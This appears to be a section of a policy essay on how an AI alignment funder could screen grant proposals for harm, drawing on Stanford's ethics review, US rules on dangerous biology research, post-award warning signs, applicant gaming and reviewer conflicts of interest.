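Since 2020, Stanford University has made a review of harm to society a condition of funding. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. Applicants to one of the university's AI institutes write a statement about the risks of their project and how they will reduce them. The institute chooses proposals on merit, and then at least two members of a separate panel read each one, including one who knows the general field and one from a different discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel either clears the project or asks the team to respond. The institute makes the final decision, but it releases no money until the review is over.

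The panel asked the teams behind all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns. Three of the small projects needed more than one round of responses. The panel asked one team whether its new AI tutor would replace teachers, and the team promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the teams with small grants, and 58% of those who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. About a third didn't reply, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so the true figure may be lower. The answers are also self-reported, and a team can feel influenced without making its project safer.

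By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Possible misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, and realised while filling in the form that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The team promised to monitor how people used the tool, but the panel wanted more. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance on dealing with this danger was inadequate.

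A panel that approves everything may be very good at improving projects, or it may find it awkward to refuse colleagues. The first-round comments were anonymous, partly to protect working relationships. Still, the process takes little effort and changed some plans before work began, and an alignment funder could copy most of it. The funder would need to add a question about capability, because Stanford's form concentrates on problems such as bias and consent. Stanford HAI also advises the US National Science Foundation that adding one or two people to an existing merit panel may take less time than setting up a separate one.

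### American rules on dangerous biology

The American government has gone much further with dual-use biology, which is research that could help or hurt people. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces a series of policies that began in 2012. It bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of making a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society.

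If a project merely could have such a result, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution must assess the project's risks and benefits and plan how to prevent the dangerous outcome. A national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If the work starts to look like the forbidden kind, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

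Nobody can yet judge how well this works. The deadlines for setting up the review body, issuing guidance and creating the local committees run from October 2026 to January 2027. In July the National Institutes of Health was still working with other agencies on how to apply the policy (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

The burden is already visible, because an earlier suspension continues until the new system is ready. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told the feature's writers that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

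The uncertainty comes largely from the policy's wording. Agencies must refuse research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result but may consider research that "could potentially" have one. The policy gives no probability for either phrase, so a 5% chance might fall under either. An alignment funder with a similar rule should state the probability at which it refuses a proposal, even if its reviewers can only roughly estimate each proposal's risk.

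The rules also don't yet cover privately funded research, although officials plan to look into it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. This gap would be much larger in AI, where companies run most of the biggest experiments with their own money.

### Watching the project after the award

Regulators keep watching a drug after they approve it, because some harms appear only when many people have taken it. The FDA can add warnings or require further studies, and CIOMS extends benefit-risk assessment over a product's whole life. A funder can do something similar by agreeing on warning signs with the team before the project starts. For the invented proposal, these might be:

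| Warning sign | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| The method raises a small model's general scores by two points or more | Delay publication while the reviewers estimate H1 again |
| A developer asks for the recipe but describes no use for oversight | Tell the funder before replying |
| A developer cites the method as a reason to release a model | Publish the method's known failures within a month |
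| The team wants to train a developer's most advanced model | Stop until an outside expert has checked the containment |

The funder can enforce this through grant payments. AISI planned to pay the Alignment Project's grantees monthly in arrears, after they reported on their milestones, with one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Those milestones are about delivering the research, but grantees could cover the warning signs in the same report. Payment in arrears is hard on small groups without savings, so the funder may need to use the exception fairly often.

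Stopping the money can also discourage teams from reporting problems. If one team loses its salaries the day after it reports a problem, the next will be slower to report one. The funder could promise three more months of salaries to a team that reports a warning sign itself, and withhold them if the team concealed it.

All this has to happen before publication. Unlike a regulator, who can prevent most later injuries by withdrawing a dangerous drug, a funder can't withdraw a published method, because other people have copies and have learned from it. Ending the grant at that point could even make things worse, since the people who understand the method's faults would stop working on them while developers went on using it. The funder should therefore make a separate decision just before publication, using the latest test results and new estimates for H1 and H2. After publication, paying to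 fix the method's faults may do more good than ending the grant.

The funder also needs to check whether its forecasts were accurate. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics review before a project can become a box-ticking exercise, and that reviewers should look again afterwards. A register of forecasts and later verdicts would let the funder compare the two. Suppose reviewers forecast a 12.5% chance of some harm for each of 40 independent grants. If the forecasts were right, about five cases should occur, and the chance of ten or more would be only about 2%, so ten or more would be good evidence that the reviewers had been too optimistic.

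### Gaming and conflicts of interest

Applicants who know that a funder subtracts points for harm have a reason not to disclose possible harms. Stanford's early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues required applicants to say what they would do about it. This helps, but it can also lead applicants to make easy promises, so the funder should make the important ones conditions of the grant.

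Someone other than the applicants should also check for what they leave out. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and staff or outside experts then examined the proposals in line for funding. The American biology policy allows the national review body to audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say that their work isn't dangerous. If five of 100 applicants were hiding a serious harm, a random audit of 25 would have a 77% chance of including at least one of them. Each of the five would still have a 75% chance of not being audited, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter them despite those odds.

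A team can also move the dangerous part of its work to another grant. Under the U.S. Government policy, institutions must report risky biology research they do with non-federal money. An alignment funder could ask applicants to list related projects and who pays for them.

AI companies that co-fund grants, as several do in the Alignment Project, have a more awkward conflict of interest, especially when they can score applications by their own criteria. For a company that sells AI models, the harm in H1 is partly a way to improve its product. Its staff could sincerely want safer AI and still give that harm too little weight.

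Withholding the recipe could make this worse. If the team sends detailed monthly reports to all its funders, a company that funds the work could learn the method while the company's critics and competitors couldn't. That might make H1 more likely, and the public couldn't check the work. Companies could still contribute money and computing power, and answer factual questions about what developers are likely to adopt. But they shouldn't set the weights, decide what the team publishes or see methods that it withholds from others.

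Individual reviewers can have similar conflicts. A reviewer may work for a developer that wants to use the method, or may be working on a rival method. The biology policy requires the national body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But alignment is a small field, and excluding everyone with a connection might leave nobody who understands the proposal.

The funder can instead ask reviewers to declare their interests, and check whether removing the answer of any reviewer with a declared interest would change the decision. Suppose the reviewer who gave H1 a 2% chance in the original version of the invented proposal works for an AI company. Removing that answer raises the pooled probability from 12.5% to 18.9% and lowers the expected effect from +7.5 to +2.4. If the reviewer who said 60% is developing a rival method, removing only that answer lowers the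 probability to 7.4% and raises the expected effect to +11.6. The expected effect stays positive in both cases, so the funder could keep both reviewers and publish their interests alongside the decision.
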